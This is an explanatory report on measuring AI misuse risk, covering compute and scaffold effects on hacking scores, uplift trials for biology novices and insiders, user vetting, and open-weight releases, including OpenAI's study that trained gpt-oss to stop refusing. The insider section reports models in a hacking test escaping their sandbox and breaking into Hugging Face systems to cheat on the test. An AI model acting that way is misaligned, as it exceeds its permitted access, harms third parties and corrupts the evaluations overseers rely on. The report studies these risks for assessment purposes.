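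The newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. A developer that compares its new model with last year's under the same low limit may therefore underestimate how much the risk has grown.

The gains were much less consistent outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks, and compared scores at the limits that testers usually set with scores at much higher ones:

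| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
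| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models varied widely around the first two averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gains in software partly reflect a high starting point. When UK AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving even before the usual limit. UK AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. If so, the hacking results are a poor guide to how much a biological attacker would gain from more computing.

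Evidence on better tools is also mixed. Wei and colleagues tried to improve an open-weight coding model's performance on hacking challenges from a competition for high school students, using only eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and no outside help. They raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate by varying such things as the number of attempts, the instructions, the scaffold and the model's training. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score with an experimental scaffold.

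Other changes did very little. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the nonprofit research group METR, compared those two company-built coding tools with METR's simpler default scaffolds. The company-built tools didn't appear to do better with either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Anthropic found that telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible and write its own tests raised its score on a software benchmark only from 80.8% to 81.4%. Testers therefore can't assume that multiplying their own score by a fixed number would give a better-equipped attacker's score.

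McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance at each computing budget. The low end shows what a poor attacker could do and the high end what a rich one could do, so a reader can take the budget from a profile in the previous section and find it on the curve. The curve also shows whether the testers stopped too soon. All ten models that UK AISI ran on its set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds.

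### What a failed test can show

If a red team uses a model to break into a realistic network, the model can help somebody do that. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have stopped too early, used the wrong tools or prompted it badly. According to Zhang, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger didn't expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future.

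In the 2% example, a team that makes 10 independent attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who then makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one. The most likely outcome is therefore that the team accurately reports that the model failed and the attacker later succeeds.

Krueger's statement is probably too strong for weak models. Assessors can get evidence that a weak model is safe by testing it on something much easier than the harmful task. One of NIST's examples is to ask a model to find security flaws in short snippets of code. If it can't, it is very unlikely to find them in large, real programs. Anthropic similarly uses "rule-out" evaluations as early stand-ins for its capability thresholds. These evaluations stop being useful once the model passes, because the developer still knows little about whether it can do the harder task.

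Opus 4.6 had reached this point in several areas by February 2026. It scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. The model had also roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic ruled out that ability mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

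For CBRN weapons, Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a range of biology tasks. But it was slightly less helpful in a trial with experts, and it made critical errors that would have caused the resulting procedures to fail. Anthropic decided that the model was below the next threshold, but warned that clearly ruling out that threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Anthropic also admitted that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors, the capabilities that mattered and how these would translate into real risk, partly because it couldn't access restricted information.

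Better elicitation would solve only part of this problem. With more computing time, Anthropic could have learned more about what Opus 4.6 could do, but nothing about what a weapons programme lacks.

### Do laboratory scores overstate the danger?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, make the opposite complaint, that a capability score covers only part of what determines how often attackers will use a model. They argue that the harm depends on who the attackers are and what they do with the model. Attackers adopt a new tool if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or gets past defences. A model can do well on a benchmark without offering any of these advantages.

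Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. A nonprofit's separate count of phishing fell suddenly that year after a provider of free web domains shut down. The difficulty of writing emails had probably not been limiting the criminals.

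These figures are old, so they don't show that attackers are ignoring the much stronger models of 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. The underlying argument still applies, because a model can get better at a step that never held attackers back.

Strong elicitation can make a laboratory test less like ordinary misuse. Few attackers have the conditions created by a tester who removes the safeguards, allows 50 million tokens, tells the model when it is right and counts one success in 30 attempts as a pass. Reliability also matters. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that people can't necessarily hand over tasks that a model completes half the time, since some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A group that expects to be arrested after its first mistake needs a more reliable model than a fraudster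 who sends a million messages and can tolerate many failures.

Grading can introduce further errors. Jin and colleagues had an AI model score the responses of 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, and compared some of the scores with those of three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the AI grader scored the usability of harmful answers 18.4 points higher than the experts did, which overstates the danger. But it also scored the models' resistance to persistent requests 23.8 points higher, which understates the danger. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader only to rank models.

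A strongly elicited result is a reasonable estimate of what a capable, well-funded group could get from the model, though it may still be too low. It is too high to be a good estimate of what a typical malicious user will achieve. Most automated tests also leave out the user, who may misunderstand a correct answer or never ask for it. Measuring these effects requires trials with human participants.

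## How much does AI help novices and insiders?

A correct answer from a model helps some people more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how bad the harm would be. The rungs of the ladder are expertise, money, materials, equipment, access and anything else the attacker needs. Most attackers start with some rungs in place, and AI can add others by providing information, writing code, troubleshooting or working faster.

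A novice who wants to make a weapon may lack almost everything needed to do it. A laboratory technician already has equipment, materials and building access, so the same advice from an AI could supply the last thing missing.

The ladder picture is slightly misleading, because a climber can skip a missing rung, but an attack with a missing step usually fails. A chain of probabilities shows the difference better. In this invented example, an attack has three steps, and a model helps only with the first.

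| Attacker | Knows what to do | Can do the practical work | Can get materials and access | Completes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Novice with AI | 40% | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Insider without AI | 10% | 60% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Insider with AI | 40% | 60% | 90% | 21.6% |

The model quadruples both attackers' chances of success, but the novice's chance rises by 0.15 percentage points and the insider's by 16.2, which is 108 times as much. The example assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, and that a model can't teach practical skill. Researchers have tested the second assumption, at least for novices.

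### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials follow the pattern described for the extremist cell, with one group using AI and the other only the internet. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may be younger, keener or better at science than those who don't, and researchers could mistake those advantages for the effect of the AI. In good trials, researchers also register their main measure in advance and hide each participant's group from the people who judge the results.

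Researchers who want to give a comparison group only the internet now have to block the AI summaries that search engines show. A developer interested in marginal risk may prefer to compare its model with AI that attackers can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either an early version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a dangerous biological project. Fewer of the Beam users' submissions scored above zero, and their top score was lower. Reflection acknowledges that the difference in this small trial wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Even a clear result wouldn't show how much either model helps novices beyond what they could do with a search engine.

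Early trials found little benefit from using language models. RAND reported in January 2024 that teams' plans for biological attacks were not significantly more viable with a language model than without one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable.

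### Novices at a computer

A trial by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the six attacker attributes.) Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

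Novices' accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI as with only the internet, at a little over 17% compared with about 5%. That's a large improvement, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Its 95% confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, the value for no effect.

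The trial was only partly randomised. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating in a fixed order between having AI and not having it. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to groups for the coding tasks. Most of them did just one task. A few participants found some of the test questions online, so the researchers stopped using one set early.

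AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, scores were similar, at 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers attribute this to having given everyone the published paper that contained the key information, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to help, which makes this result less reliable. If their explanation is right, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and selecting information, and would be smaller for an attacker who already had the right paper.

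The novices with AI did better than the experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI or ask colleagues, while the novices had more generous limits.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. An attacker who copied the model's answers might therefore have beaten most participants. As people learn when to trust a model, uplift could rise even if the models stay the same.

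Novices also struggled to tell good answers from bad ones. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. A confident mistake might lose a few points on a written test, but it could waste weeks of work for someone following a long procedure. The models' safeguards made little difference, since about 90% of participants using AI gave no sign of having trouble with them.

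### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices working in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

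The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks without protocols or teachers, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

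The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Hardly anyone did, and the AI group did slightly worse:

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The difference between four people and five could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that AI was useless. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed an effect that would matter a great deal to a biosecurity official.

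Other measures mostly favoured AI. On one basic task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

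Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, 1.4 is probably a better summary of the trial than "no effect". A fivefold improvement from those models is also unlikely, because it is well above the top of the range.

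### Why the results differ

Most participants in the Cambridge laboratory trial failed even though they had knowledgeable models for eight weeks. According to METR (2026), one of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. CSIS describes another trial in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol.

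Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to handle a delicate sample, but the novice still has to develop steady hands and learn what a healthy sample looks like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small for firm results, also distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift" in what people can do in the lab.

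Novices also ask worse questions than the specialists who write benchmarks. Of the novices with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Using AI more didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this, so more prompting alone wouldn't solve the problem.

On the task that required the most specialised advice, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

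A chain of physical tasks also requires success at every step, while a test gives credit for each correct answer. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Improving at one task can therefore barely raise the chance of completing them all if the others remain hard.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people have exaggerated how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that trials like this one understate the risk. The laboratory trial gives this view some support. More than half of the novices with only the internet completed the basic task on which AI seemed to help, even though that task had a reputation for needing a mentor. Automation could weaken the barrier further. In three laboratory tests described in the review, a model wrote instructions that directed a robot through routine work,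 so nobody needed the manual skill.

The trial was easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to hide. But it was also harder, because participants worked alone, couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. The models also date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until developers publish results from such trials, assessors have no good measurement of how much the models of late 2026 help with laboratory work.

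This offers little reassurance about hacking. A computer attack has few physical steps, and a model connected to the right tools can do much of the work itself, so a novice may not need to acquire the skill. The gap between written and practical performance should therefore be much smaller for hacking.

### What changes with more expertise

The novices in these trials lacked the experience and access that make insiders dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Specialists probably gain more in speed and troubleshooting than in basic skills, but AI can also help them with hard questions in their own fields. On one set of difficult virology questions, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering in their own areas scored 22.1%.

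There is little direct evidence for this pattern. Hong and colleagues tested whether biology experience changed the effect of AI on one task and found no sign that it did. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it couldn't show how AI affects a trained technician's work. Chan and colleagues want future trials to report results for each level of expertise, and to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Such a trial could show which column of the table at the start of this section a model changes, and for whom.

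### Three kinds of insider

People use "insider" for at least three groups, and a developer can do very different things about each.

Staff at an AI developer may have access to the model's weights or to a version without safeguards. They wouldn't need to get past the filters that stop ordinary customers, and they could pass the model to somebody else. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding took technical documents rather than a finished model, but the case shows that employees do steal from AI developers.

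The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* focuses mainly on insiders. It defines insider threats as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to an organisation's sensitive resources. Examples include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get hired. The definition also covers accidental leaks of a model. Companies that follow the Code check the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights, train employees to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of their personnel. The European Commission notes that the chapter containing these measures applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

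NIST similarly advises developers to limit who can reach the weights and to consider requiring two people to approve access. For models that pose severe risks, it suggests logging what employees ask, allowing only some of them to use the model, and keeping the usual safeguards on for staff. That last measure is easy to overlook, because a company might protect the weights carefully and still let hundreds of employees use an unfiltered version.

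The Code includes AI models because an AI agent can have a password and a job, much like an employee. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes this argument about models with access to classified documents and government networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a hacking test had got out of their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This wasn't misuse in the usual sense, because nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, but it shows why the Code expects companies to isolate their models as well as vet their staff. An insider could also direct an agent that has more access than the insider does.

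The second group works at a laboratory, a power company or any other organisation that could be a target or a source of materials. The AI developer didn't hire these people and can't watch them at work. Their questions may look like any other professional's, because most of the time they are asking about ordinary work.

The best-known suspected insider attack is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had both access and decades of expertise, and a chatbot would have added very little. AI could make more difference to an insider who has access but lacks expertise, such as a support worker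 who can log in to every computer in a company but couldn't write an attack program.

The third group is users approved for less restricted models. They are insiders only because a developer has decided to trust them. A security researcher may need a model that will look for flaws in software without refusing, and a vaccine laboratory may need detailed answers about dangerous diseases. NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, where somebody breaks into a system, from unauthorised use, where somebody misuses access they legitimately have. Stronger access controls help prevent the first but not the second, because an approved user already has access.

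### What checking users can show

Developers have begun to make more of these decisions about trust. Zhang's study of attacker profiles gives two examples from Anthropic. The company has an identity-verification policy for Claude, and it withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, restricting access through Project Glasswing. The Code lists access for vetted users as one way to release a model in stages, admitting more people as the developer learns from monitoring. NIST suggests giving vetted outside researchers versions with fewer safeguards to test.

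Verification can show that a document is genuine, that it belongs to the person presenting it, and perhaps that the person works where they claim to. This gives the developer somebody to contact or report if things go wrong. It also makes it harder for one person to open dozens of accounts, and may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

A check can't show what somebody intends to do. The person may also change afterward, share their account or have it stolen. A developer that approves a whole company relies on that company to know its own employees.

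Suppose 10,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 10 of them plan to misuse it. Eight have no relevant job or training, and the check rejects them. The other two work at respectable laboratories, and the check approves them. The check stops 80% of the malicious applicants, but the two it approves have skills and materials that the others lack. With the probabilities from the start of this section, the eight novices with AI would be expected to complete 0.016 attacks (8 × 0.2%) and the two insiders 0.43 (2 × 21.6%), so the check would remove less than 4% of the expected attacks.

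The example is deliberately unfavourable to verification, which can still help. A good programme would also ask what the applicant needs the model for, unlock only that ability and monitor how the applicant uses it. If a microbiologist approved for work on one disease started asking about another, the developer would at least have a reason to investigate. But verification relies on credentials, so it works best against people who have none. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring.

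### Many novices or a few capable people?

The evidence on novices doesn't show whether a developer should worry more about novices or insiders. In the opening example, the model adds as much risk through one insider as through 108 novices who make a serious attempt. Novices would matter more if there were 1,000 such novices for every insider, but nobody knows the real ratio.

The example may also underestimate what insiders know, because many of them already know what to do. Suppose AI raises an insider's chance of having the necessary knowledge from 90% to 100%. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 48.6% to 54%. This gain of 5.4 percentage points equals the combined gain of 36 novices whose chances quadrupled, but it is a relative improvement of only 11%, which a small trial would almost certainly miss. A developer that reports only relative improvements could conclude that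 its model hardly helps experts and overlook the larger increase in risk.

Severity also matters, because a capable person who succeeds may do far more damage than a novice who does. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about states. A state probably gains little relative to what it already has, but a modest improvement could still be important when the state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced facilities.

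For fraud and simple hacking, novices are probably the bigger concern, because attempts are common, materials are cheap, and a small gain for each of thousands of people can hurt many victims. For biological weapons, the physical steps still stop most novices, so people who already have laboratory skills and access seem more worrying for now. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* appear to think that novices' laboratory skills are only part of the problem. They predicted that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

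This balance could change quickly if robots or better instruction remove the need for manual skill, because far more people lack laboratory training than have it. A developer that can afford only one large biological trial would probably learn most by testing people with a year or two of laboratory experience. They have enough skill to act on good advice, and they far outnumber specialists.

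## What changes when anyone can download the model?

When an approved microbiologist starts asking about a different disease, a developer that runs its model as an online service can investigate and close the account. If the developer has published the weights and the microbiologist is running a private copy, the developer never sees the question.

Suppose the developer of the coding-and-biology model learns, a month after release, that the model is much better at one dangerous task than the tests showed. If the model is an online service, the developer can add a filter for all customers that same day. It can also search its records for people who have already used the model for that task, block them, and withdraw the model if the problem is bad enough. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and malicious users have the least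 reason to.

UK AISI describes these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into an open-weight model. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

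Testing only the developer's published version covers just one of the many versions that people will run. The assessment also has to cover tools that don't exist yet. The published weights stay the same, but attackers will get better scaffolds, cheaper computing and newer models to combine with the old one.

Cheaper computing alone can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. If each independent attempt with the earlier model has a 2% chance of success and costs $1,000 in computing, an attacker with $10,000 can make 10 attempts, for an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price halves every year, the same money buys 80 attempts after three years, and the chance rises to 80%. A company that runs its model as a service can reassess it each year and tighten the safeguards, but one that publishes the weights has to allow for those three years of falling prices before release.

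### OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. The researchers worked at OpenAI, so they made an altered version of its gpt-oss models themselves before the release and kept it private.

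They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, after which it refused almost nothing. They also trained it further in biology and hacking to see how high its scores would go. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is in the fourth tier for both money and technical sophistication in the scheme described earlier, which makes it much more capable than the attackers most policies mention.

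In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means the model gives novices meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and three open-weight models. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They gave more weight than usual to the comparison with existing models because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release.

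| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
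| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not tested |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the biology gain came from ending the refusals and giving the model a web browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model failed those tests mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, and brief training in hacking didn't fix these problems. Other methods raised the hacking scores by no more than four percentage points.

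Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges at least once. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts against a target they can reset, but probably not against a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either area. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

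The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals, and one of its weaknesses supports the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. That would make gpt-oss seem to add more to attackers' capabilities than it did.

The study has other weaknesses. The training dataset was fairly small and the tools were simple. Nobody tried to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, or tested whether real novices did better with the altered model. OpenAI also chose the comparisons, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although the nonprofit SecureBio helped with the outside biology tests.

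The hardest limitation to fix is that one team stood in for every future attacker. OpenAI had some of the best training methods available in August 2025, so its team could probably do more with gpt-oss than nearly any criminal at the time. But an ordinary attacker a few years later may have methods that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. The result is best read as an estimate of what attackers could do with the tools of 2025, with an unknown amount to add for later tools.

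The study also shows that developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to limit misuse. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in biology, and could add safeguards to it. With gpt-oss, OpenAI couldn't rely on any safeguard staying in place, so the model's own capability had to be low enough for release.

### Can developers make weights that resist alteration?

Developers would be freer to publish weights if the weights stayed safe after someone altered them. One proposal is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that anyone altering the model has less of it to recover.

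OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, did the same to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't had the same cut, and compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have given little protection. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may also gain little by training the model on more biology, but they didn't test this. Halving the data is also a weak form of filtering, since a model can learn a good deal from the remaining half.

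*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, reports an encouraging result: filtering the training data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Such safeguards may still fail, though, and AISI wrote in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Until one does, assessors should assume that a capable attacker can access any of the model's capabilities.

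### Assessments of the 2026 models

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss, and government testers now assess some of them within weeks of release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST's centre, then still called CAISI, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. The report concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

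CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These results can both be right, because the testers gave the model different tasks. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since an attacker with the weights has other options.

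The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were out, the British and American institutes jointly released the next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On UK AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

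The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. That is a big change from the gpt-oss study a year earlier, when no model could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The two studies used different networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The newer network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because it had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms.

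Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

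Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could benefit too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. But they point out that CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Irregular's result is consistent with their conclusion as well.

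### How far behind are open-weight models?

Assessors often describe open-weight models by their lag, meaning how long ago a closed model reached the same level. In the latest estimate for general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models that the public could use. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

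The estimated lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The table adds Epoch's figure for general ability and estimates from UK AISI, CAISI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness.

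| Source | Date | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | Leading models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
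| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Best models since January | 4 months on average |

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight developers are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch's two estimates are consistent with a larger gap in hacking, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability.

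Timing explains some of the difference. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2's lag was short because it matched models released before those jumps, and UK AISI warned that this result didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the newer ones. Barry's estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model on which Raschka's lower figure is based.

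The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The figure grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also leaves out closed models that their developers kept private, and including them could make the lag longer.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers can download something similar. It estimates that this lag has fallen from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Neither AISI's tests nor a general score like Raschka's can show how far behind open-weight models are in biology.

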